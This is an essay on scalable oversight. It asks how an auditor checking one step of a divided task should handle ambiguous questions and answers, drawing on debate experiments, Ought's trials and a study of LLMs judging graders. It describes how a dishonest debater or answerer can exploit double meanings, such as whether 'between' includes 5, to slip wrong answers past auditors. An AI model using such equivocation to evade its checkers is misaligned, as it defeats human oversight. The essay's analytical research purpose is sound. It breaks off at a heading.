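# How an auditor should handle ambiguous questions and answers when checking one step of a divided task

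## Auditing one step of a divided task

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that is too large or too difficult for the supervisor to check directly. To train a system, developers need to tell good output from bad. Often a person does this by inspecting the output, but for some tasks that takes too long. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports, yes or no, whether the company has violated each law. An expert could confirm the report by reading the same pages, but that is a lot of work for one training label.

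*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks "beyond human scale", which one person can neither perform nor understand well enough to judge a system's performance. The results may show after some years whether the work was good, but learning from such late feedback is very slow. The paper proposes iterated amplification, which divides such a task. A person facing a hard question writes subquestions that would help answer it, copies of the AI system in training answer them, and the person uses the replies to answer the original question. The system then learns to imitate what the person and the copies produced together, so the copies used in the next round are better at answering subquestions.

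Their example is the choice between two designs for a public transit system. It splits into questions about usefulness, total cost and risks. Usefulness splits into questions about capacity, delays and the groups of riders each design serves badly, and capacity splits further, down to questions about current ridership and the load on particular bottlenecks. This reduces a hard judgement to questions of manageable size. In the paper's experiments, a hand-written algorithm divided five toy computing problems, and Christiano and colleagues concede that these experiments provide no evidence on whether people can divide messy real tasks.

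Each step of such a tree is a node, which consists of a question, its answer, and the subanswers that the answer relies on. The parent is the person or system that asks a subquestion and uses the reply, and the child is the one that replies. The interface is the text they exchange, which may be all that an auditor sees. In iterated amplification, an independent copy of the system answers each subquestion, so the child doesn't receive anything the parent had in mind but left out of the text.

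An auditor can check a single node without examining the rest of the tree. The auditor draws a node, reads its question, subanswers and answer, and decides whether the answer is right, assuming the subanswers are correct. At the bottom of the tree there are no subanswers, so the auditor checks the answer against the facts. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used a similar arrangement to train a model to summarise novels. The model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until it had summarised the whole book. The researchers sampled a node and asked people who had not read the book to choose the better of two summaries of that node's input. The researchers estimated that judgements that required reading the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per data point.

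Checking a few nodes can be enough to catch a wrong result, and Guan and colleagues supply the reasoning for one favourable case. Suppose that a result is robust, meaning that it stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the small answers beneath it change. A wrong result then needs more than a fraction ε of wrong small answers. An auditor who draws k answers at random will draw no wrong one with a probability below (1 − ε)^k. With ε at 5% and 60 draws, that probability is under 5%. (Their protocol also makes the system prove that the small answers really do combine into the claimed result.)

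All of this assumes that the auditor recognises a wrong answer when they see it. If half of the wrong answers look right, the bound in the same example rises from under 5% to about 22%. Many trees are also not robust. In a tree that adds up counts, for example, one wrong count makes the total wrong.

A missed error occurs when the auditor passes an answer that is wrong on the relied-on reading, which is the meaning the parent actually uses, and a false alarm occurs when the auditor fails an answer that is right on that reading. The theory of interactive proofs has corresponding requirements for a whole procedure, which is sound if it seldom accepts a wrong result and complete if it accepts a right one. For checks done by a person, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets separate limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check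 incorrectly. Ambiguity can cause both problems, but a check that passes false claims is more awkward because the auditor can follow every instruction carefully and still get the wrong result.

How much a false alarm or a missed error matters depends on how the verdicts are combined. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested single-step checking with human participants. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built a small tree of subclaims and quotations to support it. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge then saw only one step and estimated how likely the claim was, given the evidence for it. Ought accepted a tree only if every step passed. Under that rule, false alarms accumulate. If judges wrongly and independently failed one sound step in ten, a sound tree of four steps would fail about a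 third of the time. Ought still cared most about avoiding missed errors.

### Four defects that look alike

Unclear language contributed to both kinds of error in Ought's experiment. At one setting of the pass mark, 9 of the 49 trees passed although the main claim was false, and 12 failed although it was true. Ought traced 3 of the 9 partly to ambiguous or figurative evidence. Of the 12, it listed 5 in which the truth of the main claim was ambiguous and 3 with an ambiguous or poorly defined claim. These counts are rough because the categories overlap and rest on Ought's own reading of the trees after the experiment.

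Here, "ambiguous" covers several problems in which a text has more than one admissible reading. An admissible reading is a meaning that a competent reader could reasonably give the text. A question or answer is underspecified when at least two admissible readings lead to different verdicts. Each verdict is then defensible, and what would resolve the conflict depends on what caused the ambiguity.

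A text is ambiguous in the narrow sense when it has several distinct meanings. In the transit tree, a parent might ask which design costs less. "Cost" could mean the price of construction alone or construction plus decades of maintenance, and one design may well be cheaper to build but more expensive to maintain. The auditor can list the meanings and reach a clear verdict on each, but the question doesn't specify which one applies.

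A term is vague when it has no sharp boundary. Suppose that a child answers, "Delays will be rare." One late train in a thousand is rare and one in three is not, but English has no exact cutoff between them. There is no short list of meanings to choose from, and somebody has to draw a line. Vagueness is common in the work that people want to delegate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) observes that many tasks have inherently subjective or fuzzy descriptions, and gives this as a reason why humans must verify the output.

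When context is missing, the text has a definite meaning, but the auditor can't see the part that settles it. One of Ought's claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which fit teenagers when read alone. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and the full review makes this fairly plain (one of the group is a college graduate). In the pattern Ought describes, a short quotation makes the claim more than 60% likely, and the full text brings it below 10%. The correcting evidence was scattered through the review, so it was hard to fit into another short quotation. Wu and colleagues had a similar problem with passages from late in a book, which may make little sense without what came before, so they put earlier summaries in front of each passage. Choosing a meaning or setting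 a cutoff would be the wrong repair in such cases, because the auditor needs to find the meaning the text already has.

Even a clearly worded question may lack a standard for how exact or how certain the answer must be. Suppose a child puts the capacity of a bottleneck at 10,000 passengers an hour and the true figure is 9,700. That answer is right for a rough comparison of two designs but wrong for an engineer who needs the figure to within one percent.

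Certainty raises the same question, and Ought's data show how much the answer can affect the results. Its judges gave likelihoods, so Ought had to decide which judge's estimate to use for each step and how high it had to be. In one setting it took nearly the lowest estimate and set the pass mark at 29%. Of the trees that passed, 90% had true main claims, and 38% of all the true claims passed. When it applied the median estimate and a pass mark of 75% to the same judgements, those figures fell to 60% and 25%.

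A node can have several of these defects at once. Ambiguity and missing context are particularly hard to tell apart, because the difference may lie entirely in text outside the node. A word with two meanings is ambiguous if nothing in the tree settles which one is meant. If the word is defined in another node, the auditor only lacks context, but the text the auditor sees is the same in both cases.

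### The primes example

An arithmetic example from research at OpenAI in late 2019 shows how an unclear word can keep a wrong answer from being caught. The research was on debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. People stood in for the AI systems in these experiments. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a format in which the debaters pick one disputed claim in each round and argue about it in the next. The judge ends up deciding a very narrow question, much as an auditor does when checking a sampled node.

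The question is how many prime numbers there are up to 10. The answer given is 5, and it rests on two subanswers: there are "3 primes between 0 and 5" and "2 primes between 5 and 10". The true total is 4, since the primes in question are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Everything depends on whether "between" includes the number 5. (Whether it includes 0 and 10 makes no difference, as neither is prime.)

| Where 5 belongs | "3 primes between 0 and 5" | "2 primes between 5 and 10" | Do the two counts add up to the total? |
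|---|---|---|---|
| In both ranges | True: 2, 3, 5 | True: 5, 7 | No, 5 counts twice |
| In the lower range only | True: 2, 3, 5 | False: only 7 | Yes |
| In the upper range only | False: only 2, 3 | True: 5, 7 | Yes |
| In neither range | False: only 2, 3 | False: only 7 | No, 5 drops out |

No row can make the whole argument sound, because the total is wrong. But each of the three parts holds in two of the four rows, so someone defending a single part can always find a meaning of "between" that makes it correct. An auditor who draws either subanswer finds a reasonable reading that makes it true. An auditor who draws the top node accepts both subanswers, adds 3 and 2, and gets 5.

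Barnes and colleagues give the general form as an argument that X is true, X implies Y, and therefore Y is true. The claim X has two reasonable readings, X1, which is true but does not imply Y, and X2, which implies Y but is false. The arguer means X1 when challenged on whether X is true, and X2 when challenged on whether Y follows. They compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when someone objects.

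In the primes tree, suppose X is "there are 2 primes between 5 and 10", Y is "the total is 5", and the lower range includes the number 5. If the upper range also includes 5, X is true, but adding the counts doesn't give the correct total. If the upper range excludes 5, adding the counts is valid, but X is false.

The pattern also appeared in the team's physics debates, where it was much harder to see. One debater argued that when air escapes from a bubble inside a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over the side of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the remaining ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The opponent had to explain this to a judge in arguments limited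 to 250 characters each. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably.

A dishonest debater exploits the double meaning on purpose, but a divided task can produce the same error without any dishonesty. If two separate children each get one of the two questions about primes, and both sensibly include both ends of the range, they will answer 3 and 2. Each child is right about the question as it understood it, and the mistake arises when the parent adds the numbers. Barnes and colleagues expect this kind of trouble wherever someone takes a small piece of an argument out of context, which is how a tree makes a question small enough to audit.

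An auditor who meets an underspecified node can respond in five ways:

- Read charitably: pass the answer if at least one admissible reading makes it right.
- Read strictly: pass the answer only if every admissible reading makes it right.
- Ask the answerer: send the child a clarifying question before giving a verdict, or, as in the cross-examination that Barnes and colleagues devised, put the question to a copy of the child as it was when it wrote the answer.
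- Flag the node: record, with the reason, that the text as written does not allow a rating.
- Require definitions in advance: have the parent and the child fix the meaning of their important terms in writing before the audit begins.

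## Which reading is correct, and how auditors miss it

An auditor can misread a node only if one of its readings is correct. Suppose the parent in the transit tree asks which of two designs costs less, and the child answers "Design A". The child meant that A is cheaper to build, which is true. The parent then uses the answer in a comparison of costs over forty years, and A is more expensive over that period. Most strangers who saw only the question and the answer would probably think of construction costs, but some would not.

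An auditor could take four positions on which reading is correct. The correct reading could be the author's meaning, which is what the child meant when it wrote the answer; the relied-on reading, which is how the parent understands the answer when using it; or the ordinary meaning, which is what a competent reader would understand from the node alone. Or there could be no single correct reading, so that "Design A" is neither right nor wrong until somebody makes the question more precise. The definitions of a missed error and a false alarm already favour the relied-on reading, and that choice needs a defence.

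### What the author meant

People usually settle a misunderstanding by asking the speaker what they meant. This works less well when the speaker has a reason to adjust the answer, as the dishonest debater in the primes example does. The researchers who ran those debates suggested defining a question's meaning as whatever a snapshot of the questioner, copied when the question was written, would say it means. The snapshot doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. An answer's meaning can be defined the same way.

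The question "Should I eat whatever you think I should eat tonight?" is an awkward case. A snapshot of the questioner can't determine whether this is a question about potatoes, because it has no access to what the other side thinks. It can still give a conditional answer: "If you think I should eat potatoes, then yes." One of the researchers was fairly comfortable with this definition for questions that debaters write during a debate, but less sure about the top-level question, which comes from a human. The researcher left open whether that question's meaning could include things the human didn't know when asking.

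Serious losses can follow when someone relies on a reading of an answer that its author didn't intend. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss of a spacecraft to a file of thruster data. The software that wrote the file gave impulses in pound-seconds, but the navigation modellers read them as newton-seconds, the unit the interface documents required. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so each thruster firing looked less than a quarter as strong as it was. Small errors built up over the nine-month flight, and the spacecraft arrived about 170 kilometres lower than planned. A later estimate put its closest approach at 57 kilometres from the planet, when it needed at least 80 to survive.

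If the programmers had pound-seconds in mind, as the software's output suggests, the figures were correct according to the author's meaning. A snapshot of the programmers would have confirmed the unit, and an auditor who used this standard would have passed the file. That would have been a fair judgment of the arithmetic, but it would not have helped the navigators.

Relying on the author's meaning also assumes that the author meant something in particular. In *Felicitous Underspecification*, Buchanan (2024) reviews a book by the philosopher Jeffrey King about remarks that work well without a definite meaning. For example, somebody on a beach watches distant surfers and says, "Those guys are good." Several overlapping groups would fit "those guys", and the speaker has no particular one in mind, but the listener still understands the remark. In Buchanan's own example, a student preparing for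 a party says that every beer is in the bucket, which could mean every beer the students bought, every beer they will serve, or every beer in the apartment. Buchanan argues that the student can't reasonably intend one of these rather than the others, because the words give the listener no way to pick it out. *Underspecification and Communication* concludes more generally from such cases that successful communication may not always involve some content that the speaker intends to share.

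A child that answers "There are 2 primes between 5 and 10" may be in the student's position, never having considered whether 5 counts. Its snapshot would still give an answer if asked, but it would be deciding only then, and another copy might decide differently. The debate researchers' formal model uses whichever answer the debater would give more than half the time. That is enough to run a debate, but if a child's copies split 51 to 49, it is a stretch to say that the child meant the majority answer.

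### What the words ordinarily mean

An auditor can apply the ordinary meaning without asking anyone, and two auditors will often arrive at the same one. Contract law also defaults to it: under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law reprinted in Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, words have their generally prevailing meaning unless the parties showed a different intention. Technical terms have their technical meaning when the parties use them in that field.

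One of its illustrations is a sale of horsemeat scraps with "minimum 50% protein". Both parties know that their trade treats 49.5% as 50%, so a delivery at 49.5% satisfies the contract, but someone who had read only the contract would have rejected it. In a tree, an auditor would raise this kind of false alarm if they didn't know a convention that the parent and child share. "Design A" leads to the opposite mistake, because an auditor who thinks of construction costs passes an answer that is wrong for the parent's comparison.

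When an author has no settled meaning, there tends to be no settled ordinary meaning either, even though ordinary meaning doesn't depend on the author. For example, general usage doesn't settle whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, or which set of surfers is meant. A node is underspecified because competent readers can reasonably differ about it, so asking what a competent reader would understand helps only when one reading is clearly more usual than the rest.

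### When two meanings have an equal claim

Sometimes neither side has a better case for its reading. The contract in *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (Court of Exchequer, 1864) was for 125 bales of cotton due to arrive from Bombay on the ship *Peerless*. Two ships named *Peerless* had sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyers said they had meant the October ship and refused the cotton the seller offered from the December one. Their lawyer argued that the parties had never agreed on the same thing, so there was no binding contract. The judges stopped him there and found for the buyers without giving reasons.

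Under the Restatement, as Open Casebook prints it, if two parties attach different meanings to a term, one party's meaning prevails when the other had reason to know of it and the first had no reason to know of the other's. Otherwise, neither meaning is binding. By this rule, the navigators' meaning would have prevailed in the dispute over the thruster file, because the interface documents gave the programmers reason to know which unit the navigators expected. In the dispute over the two ships, neither side seems to have had more reason than the other to know of the different meaning.

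A court can reasonably refuse to choose between readings, because its job is to decide which of two people should bear a loss. An auditor has a different job. If the buyers had already promised the October cotton to a mill, that promise would have failed whatever the court thought of the contract. An auditor who believes a node has no single reading could record several acceptable ratings, but the parent will still use the answer in some particular way.

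Of the positions so far, this one best suits an author who had no settled meaning, because there was no meaning to find. Its weakness is that it treats harmless and harmful cases alike. Nobody on the beach needs to know exactly which surfers are good, but the parent who adds up primes needs to know where 5 belongs.

### Why the use decides

The argument for the relied-on reading starts from this difference. It has three premises and two conclusions:

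1. The auditor checks a node to find out whether the answer at the top of the tree can be trusted.
2. A child's answer affects the top answer only through what the parent does with it.
3. What the parent does with it depends on how the parent reads it.
4. So the answer introduces an error if it is false on the parent's reading, and being true on some other reading doesn't repair this.
5. So the auditor has to check the answer on the parent's reading.

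An error can be harmless, like the rounded capacity figure that was accurate enough for a rough comparison. How an answer is used therefore determines both what its words mean and how exact it must be. An answer has its effect through one parent, except when two parents use it. If the answer has a different meaning in each, it must be correct on both readings.

The argument doesn't require the child to have meant anything definite. A parent that adds two counts of primes needs each number to fall in exactly one range, whether or not the child ever thought about 5. If Design A is cheaper both to build and over forty years, the parent's comparison has the same result on either reading, so the auditor doesn't have to choose. King's theory, as Buchanan explains it, is similar in that listeners take from an underspecified remark whatever best answers the question under discussion. When every candidate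 meaning would have the same effect, any of them is acceptable.

Buchanan objects that this can't explain what the speaker meant, because only the speaker's intentions can make a meaning the speaker's, even if it is the most useful one for the listener. This is a good reason not to confuse the parent's reading with the child's. The argument above still holds, because it concerns what has to be true for the tree to work, which may well differ from what the child meant.

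Auditing is harder when the parent's use of an answer doesn't settle which reading is correct. The parent who adds the counts of primes needs 5 to fall in only one range, but either range will do. Which count is wrong depends on which range includes 5. An auditor can conclude that one of the two subanswers is wrong, but can't tell which unless the parent has decided where 5 goes.

Developers may also want to use the auditor's verdict to train the child. Judging the child by the relied-on reading can be unfair. The child that answered "Design A" gave a sensible reply to a careless question, and a penalty would teach it little about transit costs. The fault lies in the parent's question or in what the parent did with the reply. The legal test of who had reason to know is a better guide to blame. An auditor can record that an answer is wrong for its use without recording that the child answered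 badly.

### When the auditor cannot see the use

The main objection to the relied-on reading is practical, because an auditor who draws a single node sees how that node uses the subanswers below it, but not how the parent uses the node's own answer. Every answer in the middle of a tree appears in two nodes, as the conclusion of one and a premise of the next. The wrong count of primes gets through because different auditors check the two nodes, and nobody can notice that their readings differ.

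NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) describes much the same gap in an engineering project. Neither the programmers nor the testers properly used the interface specification to check that the thruster software was compatible. The investigation board also found no evidence of a complete end-to-end test, which would have passed the figures on to the calculations that depended on their unit.

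The simplest remedy is to show the auditor the parent's node as well. This roughly doubles the reading if nodes are of similar length, and it may still not be enough. Whether "costs less" refers to next year's budget or to the next forty years could depend on the goals of the person at the top of the tree, several levels up. The parent may also never have written down how it understood the reply.

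An auditor who can't find out how the parent uses an answer has to estimate it. The child's intended meaning and the ordinary meaning of the words are useful evidence, since a parent will often read an answer in one of those ways. But this evidence can mislead, as the thruster file shows, and the estimate is correct only if it matches the parent's reading.

### Judges who saw one step

Ought's 2020 experiment on film reviews put people in roughly this position. Of the 49 trees in the analysis, 24 had a true main claim and 25 a false one. Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, while others saw one subclaim with a few short quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step, and they made 1,552 judgements on 207 steps in the larger version of the trees. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance at telling whether it was true.

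The 9 wrong passes and 12 wrong failures come from an error analysis in which Ought took a fairly low estimate for each step, the 25th percentile of the judges' answers, and passed the step if this exceeded 50%. (The accuracy that Ought reports for the same setting fits 8 wrong passes better than 9, but its list of causes names 9 trees.)

Three of the wrong passes had ambiguous or figurative evidence. The main claim turned out not to be necessarily false in 2 of those and in one other tree. All 4 trees had other problems too. The most common causes overall were that judges overlooked missing evidence or faced a step that was too complex, with 8 trees each.

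Unclear language played a larger part in the 12 wrong failures. Ought lists 5 trees with an ambiguous main claim and 3 with an ambiguous or poorly defined claim. Two trees are in both groups, so there are 6 in all. For 2 of these 6, the ambiguous main claim is the only cause Ought names. Ought also lists 6 trees with ambiguous or merely indirect evidence, which brings the total to 8 of the 12.

These are small numbers, and Ought chose its percentile and pass mark after seeing the data. Its staff wrote both the claims and the trees. The counts are also for whole trees, so they don't show how many individual steps the judges misread.

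In the claim about high-school activists, the reviewer's "kids" and "brats" were in their twenties, but the tree depended on their being teenagers. As the reviewer meant them, the quotations are true but don't support the claim. They would support it if the words meant teenagers, but then they would be false. A judge who applied either meaning would have failed the step. It looked sound only because of the ordinary meaning of the words in the excerpt.

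The opposing expert could add quotations but no comments, so nobody could write that these "kids" were adults. Quotations were limited to about 200 characters, and Ought reports that 300 would sometimes have been enough to clear up a misleading one.

More context would not have prevented every mistake. In another tree, the main claim was that the reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. One subclaim was that the reviewer was excited to see the film spreading despite the ban. This supports the main claim only if the reviewer wanted the film's politics to spread, but it was the film's artistic treatment of history that the reviewer wanted to spread. Judges of this step saw both the claim and the subclaim, so they could tell what the subclaim was for, and they still overlooked the gap. Ought attributes this to the complexity of the step, not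 to ambiguity, but here too the parent takes an answer to mean more than its evidence supports.

### The "previous dose"

More recently, Ekekezie (2026) tested whether language models can settle an ambiguity when the relevant use is visible to them. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* studied the word "previous", which refers to different things depending on the point in time from which one looks back.

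In the main example, a patient takes 20 mg of a drug. The record lists 20 mg as the current dose and 15 mg, which the patient took until six weeks ago, as the previous dose. An AI assistant proposes an increase to 25 mg. Its instructions require it to name the previous dose, which the patient should return to if there are adverse effects. Because the patient should return to the dose in effect before the proposed change, the correct answer is 20 mg, even though the record labels 15 mg as the previous dose.

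A grader then objects to the dose the assistant named, and the model under test has to decide whether the grader is right. The model receives the instructions, the patient record, the draft and the objection. Ekekezie wrote the assistant's and the grader's parts in advance and kept them fixed, so only the last decision came from a live model. The study therefore tests how a model checks a grader's check, which is a step removed from auditing a node. Each example came in three conditions.

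| Condition | Dose in the draft | The grader's objection | Is the grader right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct draft | 20 mg | The record gives 15 mg as the previous dose | No |
| Transparent | 15 mg | Going back from 25 mg means returning to 20 mg | Yes |
| Opaque | 15 mg | The dose is wrong, with no mention of what going back means | Yes |

The transparent and opaque conditions have the same draft and correct verdict. A model that does better in the transparent one is benefiting from the grader's explanation and would have trouble working out the answer without it.

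Ekekezie wrote 10 examples of this kind and tested six models on them at different levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 21 configurations. Repeating each case 20 times gave 12,600 trials. The main score was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates when the grader is right and when the grader is wrong. A model that ignored the text would score 0.5 on average.

GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 with reasoning switched off and 0.942 at its highest effort, where each trial cost about eighteen times as much as with the best Gemini configuration. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.965 at low effort. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score at two settings, but Ekekezie had used it to help write the test material and doesn't count its results as independent evidence.

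A score of 0.156 is too far below chance to result from guessing. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 sided with the mistaken grader in every correct-draft trial and rejected the correct grader in 80% of the opaque trials. Both mistakes follow from treating the field labelled "previous" as the answer.

The models' explanations for their verdicts support the same conclusion. Ekekezie had a separate model classify the explanations behind all 2,383 wrong verdicts. In the correct-draft condition, two thirds of these explanations never mentioned that going back means returning to the value before the change. In the opaque condition, 61% did mention it, but in nearly all of those cases the model still followed the label. In the transparent condition, the explanations for all 178 wrong verdicts mentioned the right interpretation, but the model still followed the label in 176. In one trial about software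 versions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that rolling back to the current version was the logical thing to do in practice, then faulted the draft for calling that version the previous one.

Deference to the grader can't account for most of this, because models also rejected the grader's correct objection in 21% of the opaque trials. When Ekekezie removed tags such as "hallucinations" and a risk level from the grader's feedback, wrong verdicts did fall to 2,024, but the improvement in balanced accuracy was statistically significant for only 4 of the 21 configurations.

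All the trials come from 10 invented examples about one word, and Ekekezie states that they show how the failure happens, not how often it would happen elsewhere. The explanations may not reflect what produced the verdicts. High scores are also hard to interpret because the correct value was always in the field labelled "current", so a model could get everything right by matching that label without considering what the dose was for.

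An ambiguity in the instructions complicates the low scores in the opaque condition. The instructions asked whether the grader was "correct" without specifying whether this referred to its conclusion or its reasoning, and a model had to choose one of two verdicts with no way to ask which was meant. In 9 of the 10 examples, the grader reaches the right conclusion by contradicting itself: it objects that 15 mg is not the previous dose, then cites the record as showing that it is. In one trial, Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning off, worked out that the fallback should have been 20 mg but still marked the grader as incorrect because the grader had argued badly. Ekekezie scored this verdict as wrong but acknowledges that the model had grounds for it.

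## Charitable and strict readings

An auditor who can't find out how the parent uses an answer still has to give a verdict. The auditor can read charitably, read strictly, or settle on one reading for a single node or for several nodes at once.

### Four rules

Let R be the set of admissible readings of a node, and let v(r) be 1 if the answer is right on reading r and 0 if it is wrong. The rules are then:

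- Charitable: pass if v(r) = 1 for at least one reading r in R.
- Strict: pass if v(r) = 1 for every reading r in R.
- Most likely reading: find the reading r* in R that the parent most probably relies on, and pass if v(r*) = 1.
- Shared reading: take several nodes together, and pass them if there is one reading that makes v = 1 at all of them.

Under the shared-reading rule, a statement must keep the same meaning wherever it appears. A subanswer must therefore mean the same thing in the node where the child defends it and in the node where the parent builds on it.

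In the transit tree, the answer "Design A" is right if "costs less" refers to construction and wrong if it refers to costs over forty years. A charitable auditor passes the answer and a strict auditor fails it. An auditor who goes by the most likely reading probably passes it, since most strangers would think of construction. The parent compares costs over forty years, so only the strict auditor is right here. If the parent had compared construction costs instead, the strict auditor would have raised a false alarm.

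Suppose that R contains the relied-on reading and that the auditor judges the answer correctly on every reading. Under the charitable rule, the auditor then never raises a false alarm, because an answer that is right on the relied-on reading is right on at least one reading. Under the strict rule, the auditor never misses an error, because an answer that is right on every reading is right on the relied-on one. An auditor who goes by the most likely reading can make either mistake.

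Those guarantees fail if the auditor doesn't think of all the readings. In Ought's film-review experiment, a judge who never considered that "kids" might be adults could have followed the strict rule and still passed the step about high-school activists.

The same definitions cover vague words if each reasonable cutoff counts as a reading. Suppose a child answers "Delays will be rare", one train in twenty is late, and reasonable people put the limit for "rare" anywhere between one in a hundred and one in ten. The charitable auditor passes the answer because some of those limits allow it, and the strict auditor fails it because others don't.

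Every extra admissible reading gives an answer another chance to pass under the charitable rule and another chance to fail under the strict one. Training a child on the verdicts therefore rewards loose wording under the charitable rule and precise wording under the strict one. Under both rules, a single far-fetched reading can decide the verdict, so it matters a lot which readings the auditor admits. The most-likely-reading rule ignores far-fetched readings, but it treats a reading that is only slightly more likely than its rival as certain.

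### Two trees of primes

The primes example shows what happens when auditors apply these rules across a whole tree. In the false tree, the subanswers are "3 primes between 0 and 5" and "2 primes between 5 and 10", and the parent adds them to get 5. An honest tree for the same question has the subanswers "3 primes between 0 and 5" and "1 prime between 5 and 10", which add up to the correct total of 4. The honest tree's author counts 5 only in the first range because they use "between" to exclude the lower end and include the upper end, but they haven't written this down.

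| Where 5 belongs | "3 primes between 0 and 5" | "1 prime between 5 and 10" | Do the two counts add up to the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both ranges | True: 2, 3, 5 | False: 5, 7 | No, 5 counts twice |
| In the lower range only | True: 2, 3, 5 | True: only 7 | Yes |
| In the upper range only | False: only 2, 3 | False: 5, 7 | Yes |
| In neither range | False: only 2, 3 | True: only 7 | No, 5 drops out |

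In both trees, each of the three nodes is right under two of the four readings and wrong under the other two. An auditor who checks the nodes one at a time will therefore pass every node in both trees when reading charitably and fail every node when reading strictly, and in either case can't tell the correct total from the wrong one.

The shared-reading rule can distinguish the honest tree from the false one. In the honest tree, all three nodes are right if 5 belongs to the lower range only. No single reading makes all three nodes of the false tree right, because both subanswers are right only if 5 belongs to both ranges, and then the counts don't add up.

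The most-likely-reading rule can do worse than either extreme. Suppose an auditor thinks "between 5 and 10" most naturally includes both ends. If the auditor uses this reading throughout, both trees fail, because the ranges overlap at 5. But an auditor who sees the parent add the two counts may well assume the ranges don't overlap, since otherwise the addition would make no sense. Judging each node by its own most natural reading, the auditor then passes all three nodes of the false tree but fails "1 prime between 5 and 10" in the honest tree, because 5 and 7 are both prime.

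| Rule | False tree (3 + 2 = 5) | Honest tree (3 + 1 = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable, node by node | Passes | Passes |
| Strict, node by node | Fails | Fails |
| Most likely reading, both ends included throughout | Fails | Fails |
| Most likely reading, chosen separately for each node | Passes | Fails |
| Shared reading | Fails | Passes |

Logicians call the false tree's mistake equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who concludes that Adam was necessarily unmarried from the premises "All bachelors are necessarily unmarried" and "Adam was a bachelor". The first premise is true if it means that a man must be unmarried to count as a bachelor. The conclusion follows only if that premise means that no bachelor could ever have married, which is false. A charitable auditor who checked the premise and the inference separately would pass both.

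### What a shared reading costs

To look for a shared reading, the auditor has to see more than one node, which takes more work than checking a single node. Checking the parent with one child at a time would limit the extra work, but it doesn't catch the error in the false tree, because every pair of nodes has a shared reading. The parent's addition and the first subanswer are both right if 5 belongs only to the lower range, and the addition and the second subanswer are both right if 5 belongs only to the upper range. The two subanswers are both right if 5 belongs to both ranges. The auditor can find the contradiction only by looking at all three nodes together.

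The smallest safe group for this kind of error is therefore a parent with all its children. If every parent has five children, the auditor reads six nodes for each one drawn. Some meanings also span several levels of a tree, as when "cost" appears in the top question, in a subquestion about maintenance and in another about one depot. The auditor may then need to read a whole branch.

The number of readings also grows with the number of ambiguous words. Ten words with two meanings each give 2^10, or 1,024, joint readings. An auditor can often discard most of them quickly, but not always. The debate researchers describe a long computation whose intermediate states are too large for a judge to read. A dishonest debater claims that state X leads to Y and that Y leads to Z, and describes each state in a few words that fit an enormous number of exact states. One exact state that fits the description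 of Y may follow from X and another may lead to Z, although no single state does both. Without cross-examination, the honest debater can't use any practical number of questions to find out which half of the claim is wrong.

If a whole tree passes, its top answer is correct under the shared reading, because the bottom answers match the facts and each later answer follows from true subanswers. But the person who asked the top question may have wanted to know something else. A tree about transit could use "cost" to mean construction cost throughout and still be useless to a city that needs to know what it will pay over the next forty years.

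### The principle of charity

The simplest reason to read charitably is that ordinary language is never completely precise. A definition of "between" needs words such as "end" and "include", and a critic could question those too. Some looseness is often harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the logician Gottlob Frege, who accepted that people may attach different senses to a term as long as it still refers to the same thing, though he wanted no such variation in a rigorous science. An auditor can safely tolerate different senses when every reading leads to the same verdict. In the primes trees, the readings put different numbers in the ranges, so the words no longer refer to the same thing.

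Philosophers have a deeper argument, known as the principle of charity. W. V. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), imagines a linguist translating an unknown language by watching how its speakers behave. If a translation has the speakers asserting obvious falsehoods, the linguist should suspect the translation before concluding that the speakers are foolish. Donald Davidson, in *Radical Interpretation* (1973), points out that an interpreter could work out what speakers mean from what they believe, or what they believe from what they mean, but at first knows neither. He proposes that the interpreter assume the speakers are mostly right and choose the meanings that make them so.

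This argument supports the shared-reading rule much better than it supports charity towards single nodes. Davidson's interpreter looks for one set of meanings that fits many sentences at once, and can't give a word a new meaning whenever the old one is inconvenient. Assuming that speakers are mostly right also allows particular statements to be wrong. An interpreter who had learned what a child means by "between" from a hundred other answers could use that meaning to conclude that this count of primes is mistaken.

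The argument is weaker still when the child may be trying to mislead. Davidson's interpreter starts with sentences that speakers sincerely hold true, and an answer written to get past an auditor isn't evidence of that kind. Quine's advice fails for a related reason. A competent deceiver avoids obvious falsehoods and chooses words that can be read as true. The auditor learns very little from finding a true reading, since an honest child's answer would have one too.

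### Reading against the writer

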